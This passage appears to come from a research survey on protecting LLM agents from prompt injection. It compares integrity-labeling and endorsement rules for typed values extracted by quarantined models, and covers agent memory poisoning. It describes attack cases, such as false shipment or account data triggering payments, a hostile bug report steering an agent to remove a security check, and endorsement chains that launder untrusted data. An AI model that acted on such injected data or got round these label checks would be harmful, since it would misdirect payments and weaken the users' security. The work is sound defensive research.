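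Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, define attacks still more narrowly. Their system, TACIT, checks the code that an agent writes against the agent's permissions and runs it only if it passes. They accept that hostile text may influence the agent, as long as it can't cause an action outside those permissions. They argue that any injection that does real harm must either leak private data or use a permission the agent was never given. The purchasing assistant is a counterexample. It has permission to pay the supplier's $80,000 invoice, and an incorrect "true" about the shipment makes it pay too early without leaking anything.

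| Study | What counts as success for the attacker | Could a false typed value count? |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob and colleagues, shopping | Agent opens the product's page but chooses another | Yes, but the attack text did not aim at the scores |
| Jacob and colleagues, calendar | Private text appears in an email | No |
| Jacob and colleagues, bug fixing | An extra file appears in the fix | No |
| Costa and colleagues | Agent achieves an injected goal in breach of the policy | Not if the policy permits the action |
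| Garby and colleagues | Agent achieves an injected goal | Yes, and false payment details succeeded twice |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Agent performs one of twelve GitLab actions | Only if it led to one of the twelve |
| Odersky and colleagues | Agent leaks data or exceeds its permissions | Not if the agent had permission for the action |

Only one attack in these studies gave an agent false data for an action the user had requested, and it was also the only one that got past RANDORI. This is a single case and involved no narrow type, but checking the account number's format would not have stopped it.

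The age of the models affects some of these results more than others. GPT-4o and o1, which produced the shopping, calendar and FIDES figures, date from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4 is also several generations old. The zeros for injected instructions should carry over to newer models because they depend on what the planner can read. The failure of WASP's original attacks shows that the undefended attack rates should not be expected to carry over. Newer planners will probably complete more tasks with hidden variables, as o1 did. They may also narrow the gap in bug fixing, although they still won't be able to read details that the schema leaves out of a bug report.

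### An attacker who aims at the value

The missing test would give the attacker a different goal, which is to make the quarantined model return a value the attacker chose and to profit from what the agent does next. In the purchasing example, the attack would succeed if the assistant paid before the pumps had left the warehouse.

The test would need an adaptive attacker who knows the question and the schema, tries many texts on the same quarantined model and keeps whichever works best. It should report the best text's success rate as well as the average. Gros and Gleave ran a similar search against judges, but no agent acted on the verdicts. Nikolić and colleagues measured the damage done on GitLab by a simulated attacker who had full control of the typed answers from the start, but they did not measure how often a real text could gain that control. Multiplying a success rate from one study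 by the damage in the other would be a poor substitute for a joint test, since the models, questions and texts all differ.

Three control conditions would make the results much easier to interpret. Honest emails would show how often the quarantined model is wrong when nobody is trying to deceive it. Emails with false claims but no injection would show how much an attacker can achieve by lying alone. Emails that contain an injection, but no false claim a human reader would notice, would show what injection adds. If plain lies work nearly every time, training the quarantined model to resist injections will do little to protect this agent, and the designer should look for a second source of evidence.

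The test should also follow each false value through to the agent's action, because the planner may catch some of them. Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing agent would be a good subject. A hostile report could point to a working security check and label it "incorrect conditional logic", one of the categories in the schema. The planner can open the file, so it may see that nothing is wrong, or it may "fix" the check by removing it. Counting how often each happens would require only a new set of bug reports and a test for whether the check has been removed.

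For the shopping agent, the experimenter could vary the number of hostile reviews and record when the purchase changes. If the attacker fully controls the score extracted from each hostile review, the number needed can be calculated from the median. A real attacker may need more, because some reviews will fail to produce the intended score, or fewer, because the planner also uses the price and description and may already have been close to choosing another product.

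## When may a system mark a typed value as trusted?

Suppose the payment tool in the purchasing example accepts only trusted input, and the quarantined model has returned "true" for whether the pumps have shipped. The assistant can pay only if that value is labeled trusted, and published designs assign the label in three ways.

Jacob and colleagues consider a value safe for the planner to read and act on if its type can't express a command. Costa and colleagues leave the value untrusted, record its type next to the label, and use a policy to determine whether the call may use an untrusted value of that type. Garby and colleagues allow a program to change the label to trusted, but argue that for values such as account numbers the justification for doing so has to come from the user, whose request made the task depend on an outside source.

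Under the type rule, the assistant pays. Under the policy rule, it pays if someone has decided that an untrusted boolean may trigger a payment. Under the delegation rule, it pays if the manager meant to rely on what the supplier says.

### What a type check proves

In Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing agent, a planner turns type-checked values into repair plans written in ordinary prose. Jacob and colleagues consider these plans safe because the planner's input was safe. The type check therefore works like a trusted label, since it clears both the values and anything the planner derives from them.

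This reasoning is sound for injected instructions but not for false values. If a stranger's report pointed to a working security check, the plan may be a page of confident instructions for removing it, and the agent that carries out the plan can't tell that a stranger chose the file.

An integrity label records influence, so a type check can't justify a trusted label. It could justify a narrower mark, such as "contains no instructions", which would be enough to decide what the planner may read but not what it may pay for.

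### Older rules for outside data

Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) gives every program and piece of data an integrity level. In the strict version, a program may not read data below its own level or write data above it. In the low-water-mark version, a program may read anything, but its level drops to that of the lowest data it has read. An agent whose conversation becomes untrusted when it reads an email follows the low-water-mark rule, and one that hides the email in a variable is closer to the strict rule. Neither rule raises the level of data that came from outside, so a business that followed either one exactly could never enter a customer's order in its own books.

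In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, David Clark and David Wilson (1987) separate protected data, such as ledger entries, from unchecked input, such as what a clerk types. Only certified procedures may change protected data. A procedure that takes unchecked input must either turn each possible input into valid protected data or reject it.

That rule sets a demanding test for a typed value: the firm must be able to accept any value that the check lets through. A tag in the subject line of a reply meets this test. A true-or-false field for whether a shipment has left doesn't, because a type check accepts "true" even if the pumps are still in the warehouse. Clark and Wilson rely on separate records to establish what happened. In their example of a purchase, nobody should authorize payment until the order, the arrival of the goods and the invoice are all on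 record, and different people should handle the different steps. If an assistant pays because of the supplier's email, the supplier both sends the invoice and certifies the delivery.

Perl, a scripting language, has a taint mode that marks outside data and blocks it from risky operations such as running a shell command. A program clears the mark by matching the data against a pattern and keeping the part that matched. Perl's security manual gives a pattern that admits only letters, digits, underscores, hyphens, dots and @ signs, on the grounds that none of these has a special meaning in the shell. But Perl doesn't check whether the pattern is safe, so a pattern that matches any text also clears the mark, a misuse that the manual warns about.

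Even the careful pattern marks data as trusted for every purpose, although its author considered only the shell. The string "-rf" passes, and a delete command will read it as an option instead of a filename. A schema has the same weakness if its output gets a single trusted label. The designer checked only that the planner could safely read the value, but the label also allows it to be used for payments.

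Perl also ignores influence through branches. If a program tests tainted data and picks one of two constants, Perl does not mark the chosen constant as tainted. Under the same rule, if an extracted boolean decided whether the assistant pays, the payment would not be marked as tainted.

### Attacker impact

Askarov and Myers do account for branches. They define attacker impact as the attacker's influence on trusted locations, the variables a program relies on. It is the counterpart of attacker knowledge, what an attacker can learn. In a program with no endorsements, the attacker should have no impact, so trusted locations should hold the same values whatever the attacker does.

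Let u be an untrusted variable and t a trusted one. The statement

t := endorse(u)

lets the attacker choose t. That is acceptable under this approach because the program's author wrote the exception, and the exception covers precisely this choice. Now suppose the attacker also controls a variable v that decides whether the program reaches the statement:

if v > 0 then t := endorse(u).

The attacker can now choose whether t changes as well as what it becomes. The author endorsed u but not v, so Askarov and Myers' type system accepts the plain statement and rejects the conditional one. It labels each point in the program according to whether untrusted data influenced whether execution reaches it, and permits an endorsement only where that label is trusted.

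They show what goes wrong otherwise with an example of a leak. A program holds a secret h and a second variable h′, both equal to 7. If u is above 0, the program endorses u and copies it into h′. It then publishes whether h′ is less than h. An attacker who controls u sees "yes" after setting it to 1, because 1 is less than 7, and "no" after setting it to 0, because h′ is still 7. If both runs had endorsed a value, the different outputs would be allowed under their definition, as a result of endorsing different values. But the run with u = 0 endorses nothing, so the program fails the definition.

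Most real programs endorse data only after a check, for example by accepting a new password if the user can supply the old one. Askarov and Myers show that for well-typed programs, a checked endorsement is equivalent to a series of plain endorsements. The program endorses the result of the check, branches on it, and endorses the data inside the successful branch. The check's result needs its own endorsement because whoever controls the data can also make the check pass or fail.

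The check must not depend on any other untrusted data either. Askarov and Myers reject a program that endorses u on the condition that it equals u′ when the attacker controls both. An assistant would make this mistake if it accepted the account number in an email because it matched the one in the attached invoice, which the sender also wrote.

### Endorsing in an untrusted context

LLMbda, the agent language of Garby and colleagues, has a similar rule, but it applies while the program runs, and it makes a badly placed endorsement useless instead of rejecting the program. The interpreter keeps a label for the current control context, written pc. The context becomes untrusted when the program branches on untrusted data. When a program endorses a value, the integrity label of the result is

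pc ⊔ target,

where the target is the label that the program asks for. In a trusted context, asking for T gives T ⊔ T = T, and the endorsement works. In an untrusted context it gives U ⊔ T = U, so the value comes back as untrusted as it was. The value keeps its confidentiality label in both cases, which means that endorsing a secret doesn't make it public.

This bound is especially useful for agents that run model-written code. If the model read the supplier's email before writing the code, the interpreter runs that code in an untrusted context, where endorsements have no effect. The system therefore doesn't have to search the code for endorsements or forbid them. A planner that writes its program before reading anything untrusted keeps its full power to endorse.

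### A chain of endorsements

The bound fails if an earlier endorsement has already cleared the data that controls the branch. Suppose the assistant extracts two values from the supplier's email, *shipped* and *account*, and runs

if endorse(shipped) then endorse(account).

Because the program endorsed *shipped* before branching on it, the context inside the branch stays trusted, and the second endorsement makes the account number trusted too. Without the first endorsement, that context would have been untrusted and the second endorsement would have done nothing. Whoever approved endorsing the yes/no answer therefore also let the supplier decide whether the program endorses an account number.

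A chain can do more damage if the agent endorses text and then gives it to a model that writes code. The interpreter runs that code in a trusted context, so an attacker who influenced the text may be able to add working endorsements to the code.

Garby and colleagues block such chains by adding a tag, E, for data that the program has endorsed. Leaving secrecy aside, a value then has one of four labels:

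| Tags | Meaning |
|---|---|
| None | Trusted, and never endorsed |
| E | Trusted because the program endorsed it |
| U | Untrusted, and never endorsed |
| U and E | A mixture of untrusted and endorsed data |

The function *robust_endorse* replaces the plain operation. It first asserts that the value has no E tag, and the program gets stuck if the tag is present. It then endorses the value and adds the tag. An endorsed value stays recognizable because combining data can add tags but never remove them.

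In the example, *shipped* now carries an E tag, and the control context takes on that tag when the program branches on *shipped*. Any value the program evaluates inside the branch gets the tag too, so the assertion fails on *account*. A planner that needs both values must endorse both before branching on either. The plan then contains two unconditional endorsements that a reviewer can find and question.

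The guard has to be an assertion because an endorsement inside an ordinary *if* would do nothing. Testing whether the value's label fits within U and S returns a result that carries those tags, so branching on the result would make the context untrusted. With an assertion, however, a blocked chain stops the program, and no library function in the language can let the program continue.

The parser must also refuse any generated code that contains the plain endorse operation, and every tool that should accept endorsed data needs a new test that permits the E tag. A designer can use these tests to limit where endorsed values can be used. If the email tool gets the new test and the payment tool keeps the old one, the system can use an endorsed value in a subject line but not in a payment.

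The rule also blocks some programs that other researchers consider sound. Askarov and Myers' version of a checked endorsement endorses the check's result and then endorses the data inside the branch, which is the kind of chain the rule blocks. Garby and colleagues haven't yet defined what robust endorsement guarantees, so there is no formal standard for judging which rule is right. Such a definition is difficult because the program above has the same final value and label as one that first selects *account* or nothing, depending on the unendorsed *shipped*, and then endorses the selection. The two programs differ only in whether the attacker's data determined that an endorsement took place, so a definition based on final results can't distinguish them.

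### Endorsing only what is on a list

*robust_endorse* controls when a program may endorse, but not how much the endorsed value can convey. For that, Garby and colleagues offer *bounded_endorse*, which lets through only the values on a fixed list, such as the tags "order", "complaint" and "general" for a reply's subject line. It works in three steps:

1. It endorses the value, whatever it is, and keeps the trusted copy.
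2. It compares the trusted copy with each item on the list.
3. If it finds a match, it returns the trusted copy. Otherwise it returns the original value, which is still untrusted.

The function must endorse the value before checking it against the list, even though this looks reckless. If it checked first, it would be branching on untrusted data, which would make the context untrusted. An endorsement inside that branch would have no effect, so even values on the list would come back untrusted.

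The function therefore briefly holds a copy of whatever the attacker supplied, labeled as trusted. This is harmless as long as only the comparison reads the copy. But a programmer who later adds the copy to an error message would release arbitrary text with a trusted label.

The list has to be a constant. If callers could supply it, a program could build the list from the supplier's email, and anything in the email would pass.

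Garby and colleagues write that one such endorsement moves at most log₂(n) bits across the trust boundary for a list of n items, and they leave a formal proof of a bound to future work. Their figure counts only the values that come out trusted. But an LLMbda program can also react to a value that isn't on the list, because it can test whether a value's label is trusted, and in a trusted context the result can itself be trusted. That adds one possible outcome, so a safe count is log₂(n + 1) bits, which raises the figure for the three tags from 1.6 bits to 2.

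The attacker has this extra choice even if the program never tests the label. If an off-list value reaches a tool that requires trusted input, the tool rejects it, so the attacker can block the action by causing such a value. Askarov and Myers' version makes the choice visible by endorsing the result of the check separately. Constrained decoding can rule out most off-list values, but a refusal by the quarantined model still counts as an off-list value.

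The list also limits each call separately, so a program could extract an account number one digit at a time and endorse each answer against a list of the ten digits, just as a series of yes/no answers can spell out a sentence. Combining *robust_endorse* with the list wouldn't stop this, because the program endorses each digit only once and doesn't branch on any of them. Only a running total of the influence let through across the whole program would stop it.

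### Leaving the value untrusted

Costa and colleagues' approach needs none of these constructs because the extracted value always keeps its untrusted label. The "true" from the supplier's email remains an untrusted boolean, so a calendar tool can accept it and a payment tool can still refuse it later. After a plain endorsement, the payment tool couldn't distinguish the value from something the manager had typed. The E tag preserves part of that distinction, but it doesn't record the value's type.

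Garby and colleagues object that exceptions of this kind are hard to audit. When a policy admits an untrusted boolean, the run doesn't record that somebody chose to trust it, so a reviewer can't tell an intended exception from a real leak. With an explicit endorsement, the reviewer can search for the line of code that grants trust. The objection is fair, but a simple remedy would be to log every call that a policy allowed only because of a value's type.

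A harder problem is that the type is a poor reason for making an exception. "Does the email ask for a meeting?" and "Have the pumps shipped?" both have boolean answers, so a policy based only on labels must treat them alike. But Costa and colleagues' policy check receives the whole proposed call, so it can allow an untrusted boolean for calendar entries and refuse it for payments. They also point out that the agent loop could keep the labelled history of the run and check conditions on it. A policy could then limit how many untrusted answers an agent acts on, or how much money it pays out because of them.

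Exceptions for booleans also weaken the protection of secrets. Costa and colleagues observe that if every consequential action must be trusted, we can presume that an agent sending confidential data to an outsider does so intentionally, since no untrusted source influenced the decision. That presumption no longer holds once a policy lets an untrusted boolean trigger the sending. The user may have chosen the file and the recipient, but a stranger may have chosen when the file is sent, much as the requester in Askarov and Myers' embargo example could choose the time.

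### Trust that comes from the request

RANDORI endorses account numbers and amounts, which no short list could contain, and Garby and colleagues accept that no useful limit on bits applies. They argue that the trust comes from the task, and that the endorsement "records that delegated trust; it does not manufacture it." For example, a user who says "pay the bill named in this file" has asked the agent to take the payment details from the file.

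Of the three accounts, this one best explains where a trusted label gets its authority. It explains why the same eight digits may deserve trust in one task and not in another, which no rule about formats can explain. It also matches ordinary practice, since a manager who tells a clerk to pay an invoice expects the clerk to read the amount off it.

However, the planner writes the endorsement, not the user. The planner is a language model, so the endorsement records a model's interpretation of what the user's request implies. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that nothing stops a planner from endorsing too freely. They suggest that a program could analyse each plan before it runs, but they leave the rules for that analysis to future work.

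What the user trusts can also differ from what the program endorses. A user who asks the agent to pay the bill in a file trusts the landlord or electricity company they believe wrote it, but the program endorses whatever the file contains at run time. In RANDORI's two failures, an attacker exploited this difference by replacing the file's contents. Delegation can justify trusting a source only if the system also checks that the data came from that source, for example with a digital signature or a record of who last changed the file.

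The request can be vague, too. "Pay the invoice once the pumps have shipped" doesn't specify who must confirm the shipment. The manager may have meant the supplier, the carrier or the firm's own warehouse. A planner could resolve this before it reads any email by asking the manager which source to believe. Delegation then becomes a specific permission that code can enforce, such as "take the shipment status from the carrier's tracking page". In the approval step of Nikolić and colleagues' design, by contrast, the user sees the extracted string and vouches for the string itself.

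### A delivery boolean, an amount and an account number

The three positions give different results when the supplier's email provides the shipment status, the amount due and the account to pay. In this example, the amount is a whole number of cents up to $80,000, and account numbers have eight digits.

| Extracted value | Capacity | The type is enough | A policy decides | The request must justify it |
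|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped: true or false | 1 bit | Accept | Accept for a reminder, refuse for the payment | Accept if the manager chose to rely on the supplier |
| Amount due | 22.9 bits | Accept | Accept up to a low limit | Accept if the manager left the amount to the invoice |
| Account number | 26.6 bits | Accept | Refuse | Accept only if the manager asked to pay whatever account the email names |

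The type rule does worst on the account number. An eight-digit account number is an integer, and Jacob and colleagues let integers reach the planner. If the firm used international account numbers, which contain letters, the same information would be a string and their rule would keep it from the planner, even though the money would be just as likely to go to a thief.

Bit counts don't help much here either. The bit counts of the amount and the account number differ by less than four, but a limit on the amount also limits the loss. There is no equivalent limit for account numbers, because a number with one wrong digit is no safer than one with all eight wrong.

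The firm can avoid endorsing either value, because it already has the agreed price in its purchase order and the supplier's account in its records. Code can compare the email's values with these and, if they match, pay using the firm's own copies. This reduces the supplier's influence on the payment details from 49.5 bits to a single match or mismatch. A mismatch should go to the manager, because a message announcing new bank details is a common form of invoice fraud.

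If the email has to determine which supplier to pay, the quarantined model can choose from the firm's list of approved suppliers, and the program can endorse that choice with *bounded_endorse*. With 500 suppliers, the choice carries about 9 bits, and the worst outcome is a payment to the wrong approved supplier, from whom the firm might recover the money.

The shipment status, a single bit, is the hardest of the three values to replace because the firm's records hold no trusted copy of it, at least until the pumps arrive. The policy rule sensibly lets the status set a reminder but not release the money. The delegation rule allows the payment if the manager knowingly accepts the supplier's word, and with it the risk of a lie. The program still has to check who wrote the message, because the manager has not agreed to let a stranger copied into the email thread answer for the supplier.

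These labels have no effect unless the tools check them. In RANDORI's banking tools, the function that sends money immediately requires a trusted recipient but not a trusted amount, while the one that schedules a payment requires a trusted amount but not a trusted recipient. Garby and colleagues describe these policies as deliberately simplified for a proof of concept. Under the rules they list, a scheduled payment could go to an account number from a stranger's file without anyone having endorsed that number.

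## What integrity label should a stored note made of typed values carry?

The purchasing assistant also saves what it extracts so that later sessions can use it. Each note records one of 64 suppliers, whether that supplier has confirmed a delivery, and one of 365 dates. There are 64 × 2 × 365 = 46,720 possible notes, so one note holds about 15.5 bits and 40 notes hold about 620.

A sensible default is to keep such a note untrusted, store its schema and origin with it, and let each tool's policy determine what the note may trigger. Trusting a value may be reasonable for a single use, but it is harder to justify once the value is stored.

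### What storage changes

On Monday, the assistant checks whether the supplier has confirmed delivery so that it can set a reminder, and stores the answer in a note. A false answer would waste an hour of the manager's time. Two weeks later, another session finds the note and relies on it to hire a crane for 14 November. Whoever accepted the supplier's word had considered only the risk of a wrong reminder, not the risk of a wrong crane booking.

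Let A be the set of actions that later sessions may take because of the note, and W(a) the worst-case loss from a wrong value through action a. One use of the note then risks up to

W_note = max_{a ∈ A} W(a).

If the assistant uses a value once and discards it, A comes from a single plan. If it stores the value, A grows with every tool and task the firm adds later, unless the note's label prevents some of them from using the value.

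The value can also become outdated. A supplier who honestly confirmed 14 November may decide a week later to push the date back, and the note will keep the old date until something updates it.

The outsider's influence also accumulates across notes, because a limit on the bits one task may extract resets when the task ends. If an outsider writes 40 emails and each produces a note, every note can pass the check while the outsider chooses all 620 bits stored in them. A planner that loads all the notes to arrange the month's deliveries then uses a schedule the outsider chose.

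If the program keeps only one note per supplier and overwrites it, the store holds at most 609 bits at any one time, however many emails arrive, because each supplier has only 731 possible states (no note, or one of 730 combinations of boolean and date). If the program also identifies the supplier from a verified sender address instead of asking the quarantined model, each supplier controls only 9.5 of those bits.

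A label helps only if the store keeps it. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that FIDES erases its labels at the end of a planner run, and proposes attaching the label to the memory entry. Without a stored label, the assistant may mistake the supplier's claim for its own record in the next session. Retrieval won't reveal the difference, because according to *The Price of Safety* (2026), it ranks memories by similarity and never checks trust.

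An agent can also lose the label when it condenses old memories into shorter ones. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how condensing can remove both the wording of an injected instruction and the record of its source, while keeping the part that later triggers an action. A typed note has no suspicious wording, so an agent in a later session can judge it only by the record of its source.

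### Four labels for the same note

Take the note "supplier 17, confirmed, 14 November". The table assumes that the store preserves the label and that every tool checks it.

| Label | What a later session may do with the note | What an attacker who chose the values gains |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted | Show it to the user, or pass it unread to tools that accept untrusted input | A false record in front of the user, and a way to block work |
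| Untrusted, with its type | The same, plus any action a policy permits for this type, such as a reminder | Control over those actions |
| Trusted, with an "endorsed" mark | Any action whose tool accepts endorsed data | Control over those actions, but no further endorsements |
| Fully trusted | Anything it could do on the manager's word | Control over every action that depends on the note, and a way to trigger new endorsements |

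The plain untrusted label gives the strongest protection. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, includes a policy of this kind, which permanently labels each memory entry when the agent writes it. Once a session retrieves a tainted entry, the session stays tainted and can't call protected tools, whatever the attacker's emails contain. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the firm could block these tools by planting notes that many sessions will retrieve.

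Adding the type to the label, as Costa and colleagues do, postpones the decision until a tool is about to use the note, when the stakes are clear. If the firm later finds its reminder policy too loose, it can change that policy, and the change will apply to every note already stored. But the type has to describe the whole record, and the store should keep the field names too, so that a policy can distinguish a "confirmed" field from a "shipped" one. The program also needs to count the notes a session has read, because type labels don't add up the bits that those notes let through.

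Garby and colleagues meant the "endorsed" mark to stop one endorsement from leading to another. When notes are stored, those endorsements can happen weeks apart. For example, one session endorses "confirmed: true" and saves it. A later session reads the note and, because the supplier seems to be in order, endorses an account number from a new email. If the store keeps the mark, *robust_endorse* would block the second endorsement, because code that the planner writes after reading the note would also run with the mark.

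Once an honest session had opened one endorsed note, the same rule would stop it from endorsing data it needs. The mark also doesn't record what the endorsement was for, so a crane-hire tool that accepts endorsed dates would accept this date even if the planner had endorsed it only for a reminder.

A fully trusted label removes even that mark, so if the supplier turns out to be a fraud, the firm can't use labels to find the affected notes.

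### Labels that outlast the query in SPA

The agent in *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) puts the plain untrusted label on everything it derives from untrusted sources. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent on Monday to fetch an invoice from Acme and keep its details, then on Tuesday asks it to pay the invoice they discussed the day before. An attacker who controls the invoice may have included an instruction, or just their own account number.

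Like CaMeL, SPA has its planner write the complete plan before any tool runs. A checker then tracks the labels through every step, and an interpreter runs the plan only if the plan passes. SPA stores each result in three parts: the value, its label, and a description that the next planner may read. The description contains the schema, the purpose of the step, the meaning of the result, and the request that produced it.

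On Tuesday, the new planner can therefore see that an account number exists without seeing the number. Its plan retrieves the number by reference, along with the stored label. If the payment tool requires trusted input, the checker rejects the plan.

SPA's quarantined model must return output that fits a schema, but the schema doesn't affect the output's label. The output gets the combined label of its inputs, so a boolean from an untrusted email is as untrusted as the email. Every step inside a branch that depends on that boolean also gets its label. SPA would therefore block a crane hire that depends on "confirmed: true" from such an email, even if the manager had typed the date.

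Girrens and Wang measured how label checks affect task completion. They split AgentDojo's 97 tasks into conversations of two to five requests and used GPT-5.4-nano as both planner and quarantined model. Without attacks, the agent completed 62.5% of tasks with the checks off and 35.3% with them on. About 45% of the runs with checks ended because the checker rejected a plan.

Hiding the stored values from later planners lowered the completion rate much less than the checks did. With the checks off, completion rose only from 62.5% to 65.9% when Girrens and Wang let later planners read the values. With the checks on, a later plan retrieved the result it needed in 89.9% of the cases where an earlier request had stored one, so a planner can usually find and use a note from a description alone.

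The attack results show much less, with success rates of 0.3% without the checks and 0.2% with them. The rate was only 0.6% when later planners could read the stored values. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the benchmark's attack is a weak test of delayed harm. They leave to future work "scoped endorsement", which would raise a label after an explicit check.

### Recovering from untrusted data in APPA

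Further reading can't restore a session's label, so *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) offers an agent other ways to proceed after a check blocks its call. Depending on what blocked the call, the agent can complete a missing prerequisite, obtain approval for that exact call, pass the data through a transformation the deployment has registered, or do the reading in a child branch.

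A child branch starts with a copy of the parent's conversation and its label. If the child reads an untrusted email, only the child's conversation becomes untrusted. Before the child reads anything, the parent fixes a schema that allows bounded types but no free text. APPA validates the child's answer and then discards the child's conversation.

The type alone doesn't raise the answer's label. Kravchenko and colleagues state that the value stays untrusted unless the deployment explicitly promotes it, yet they assume that promotion in their walkthrough without giving a reason. A support agent's child branch reads a public issue tracker and returns a ticket number, a severity and a component. The parent keeps its clean label, so it can still update internal databases. Anyone who can post on the tracker could then influence the severity in the firm's own records.

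Kravchenko and colleagues were stricter with stored data in their experiments. For tasks involving poisoned memory, they gave schema-checked answers an intermediate trust level called "attested". The agent could show an attested answer to the user, but writing to memory or delegating work required full trust. A user may notice that an answer is false, but a false memory can affect sessions in which nobody looks at it.

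Child branches let the agent complete much more work. On Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office tasks that Kravchenko and colleagues designed around APPA's features, the agent using GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of runs with child branches and 56.5% without them. No attack succeeded in either version.

### Templates and free text

The right label also depends on who wrote the rest of the note. A program can put the three values into a sentence that the designer wrote in advance, such as "Supplier 17 has confirmed delivery for 14 November." The designer can check that sentence once and know the form of all 46,720 possible notes. Only the designer's words are trusted, so the program can label them and the values separately, as FIDES does with the fields of a tool result. SPA's descriptions of stored values are similarly trusted, because the planner writes them before any tool runs.

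The program must save the note whatever the answer is. If it saves it only when the answer is "true", the note's existence reveals the answer, and the fixed words "delivery confirmed" deserve no more trust than the boolean. SPA's rule for branches would label those words untrusted.

Alternatively, the planner could read the values and write the note itself: "Pumps arrive 14 November. This supplier confirms promptly, so there's no need to chase them." Measured in bits, the supplier's influence hasn't grown. Let X be the email, Y the typed values and Z the planner's note. If the email affects the planner only through Y, then

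I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y) ≤ 15.5 bits.

By the data-processing inequality, processing Y can't add information about X. But the designer can no longer tell what those bits select. Here the planner has turned a confirmed date into a judgement about the supplier that a later session may follow as advice. If the planner had also read other untrusted text, even the 15.5-bit limit would no longer hold.

The planner's note is a string, so a policy that allows only booleans and dates shouldn't allow it. The program should label the note untrusted even if the planner read only typed values.

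### Facts and rules

The rule "skip review for supplier 17" holds 7 bits (a supplier and a boolean), fewer than the 15.5 bits in the fact "supplier 17 has confirmed delivery for 14 November". But a false rule can do more harm, because it removes the check on every later invoice, whereas a false fact affects decisions about one delivery. If the supplier bills $80,000 a month, a year without review puts $960,000 at risk.

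No value extracted from an outsider's text should set a rule, whatever label it carries. If the manager wants to exempt a supplier from review, the assistant can take the exemption from the manager's own request.

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a defence that makes a similar separation. The defence seals the agent's high-authority configuration files so that the agent can't change them while running, and sends new memory entries through a separate typed check. A designer can also leave the most powerful option out of a list. In APPA's tests, the policy let the agent sort emails only as "normal" or "spam", so no email could be marked "important".

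Several facts can also together have the effect of a rule. If the assistant's instructions are to skip review for any supplier with ten confirmed deliveries, a supplier can send ten false confirmations and earn the exemption. The assistant should instead count deliveries using the warehouse's records of goods received.

### Typed memory under attack

Little published work tests typed or schema-checked memory against an attacker. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) says dedicated work on memory-poisoning defences is limited, and *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that existing prompt-injection defences only partly cover such attacks. The write-time defences described in *The Price of Safety* scan content, check its provenance or score it for anomalies.

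The closest test is in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, where a worm is injected text that gets an agent to save it, reload it later and send it to other agents. The defence accepted a memory entry as trusted only if it fitted a schema and passed a scan for injection patterns, and it rejected the worm's text. But the experiment covered one agent framework and doesn't separate the effect of the schema from that of the scan. It also doesn't show whether the defence would stop false data, because a worm needs to store instructions. A false delivery date contains none and could pass both checks.

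APPA's memory-poisoning tasks tested typed answers drawn from poisoned memory. No attack succeeded in 300 runs, and the agent completed its task in 146 of those runs. Half the runs used a system prompt that encouraged the agent to follow embedded instructions. Under that prompt, one configuration based on FIDES let through 103 of 150 attacks, though its policy did not check the path from memory to the user.

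APPA's low completion rate is partly a scoring problem. In three of the ten tasks, correct typed answers often failed because they lacked the exact phrase the scorer required. Since no run wrote to memory, the experiment can't show what happens when an agent stores a false typed value and acts on it later.

### Conditions for raising a note's label

If a firm wants later sessions to act on a note without asking anyone, it has to raise the note's label or make an equivalent exception in a policy. Either is reasonable only under these conditions:

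1. Every field has a fixed domain that no outsider wrote, such as the firm's own list of suppliers.
2. The words around the values come from a template that somebody trusted fixed before the quarantined model read the email.
3. The raised label names a purpose, such as reminders about this order, and expires when the order closes.
4. The store limits the total number of bits it raises for each source across all sessions. A limit of 20 bits per supplier per quarter would cover two notes of 9.5 bits.
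5. The note keeps a record of its origin, including the message, the sender, the question, the time and whoever approved the higher label.
6. Before a costly action, the program checks the value again.

The purpose matters because an approval can otherwise carry over to other uses. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system in which a schema-bound summary stays untrusted when the agent writes it to memory. Before a value can be released to a sensitive tool, a user or a model acting as verifier must confirm that exact value for that tool. Later sessions can then reuse the approval, which isn't tied to a task, a purpose or a time. Reuse is a reasonable convenience for a supplier's long account number, but a typed value is often much less distinctive. If the manager approves "14 November" for the crane-hire tool because of the pumps, the same approval covers that date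 in any other crane booking.

PerMIT also lets users share memory, and an entry becomes available without further confirmation once enough of them have endorsed it. For a supplier's claim, additional endorsements are useful only if the users checked the claim independently, rather than all relying on the same false email.

If someone breaks into a supplier's email account, the record of origin lets the firm find every note that came from that account and lower its integrity label or delete it. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* proposes storing the source, trust level and history of transformations with each memory, and separating how useful a memory is from what it may authorize. The supplier's note can then help answer the manager's question about delivery dates but cannot release a payment.

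For a costly action, the firm can keep the note's label unchanged and approve a single call. APPA ties such an approval to the exact call and uses it up when the call runs, so the approval doesn't carry over to the next session. The assistant should still check the date against the carrier's tracking record before it books, because a false note can meet the other five conditions, and the supplier's latest emails would reveal a postponement but not a lie. If the carrier still has no record of the pumps, the manager can wait to book the crane.
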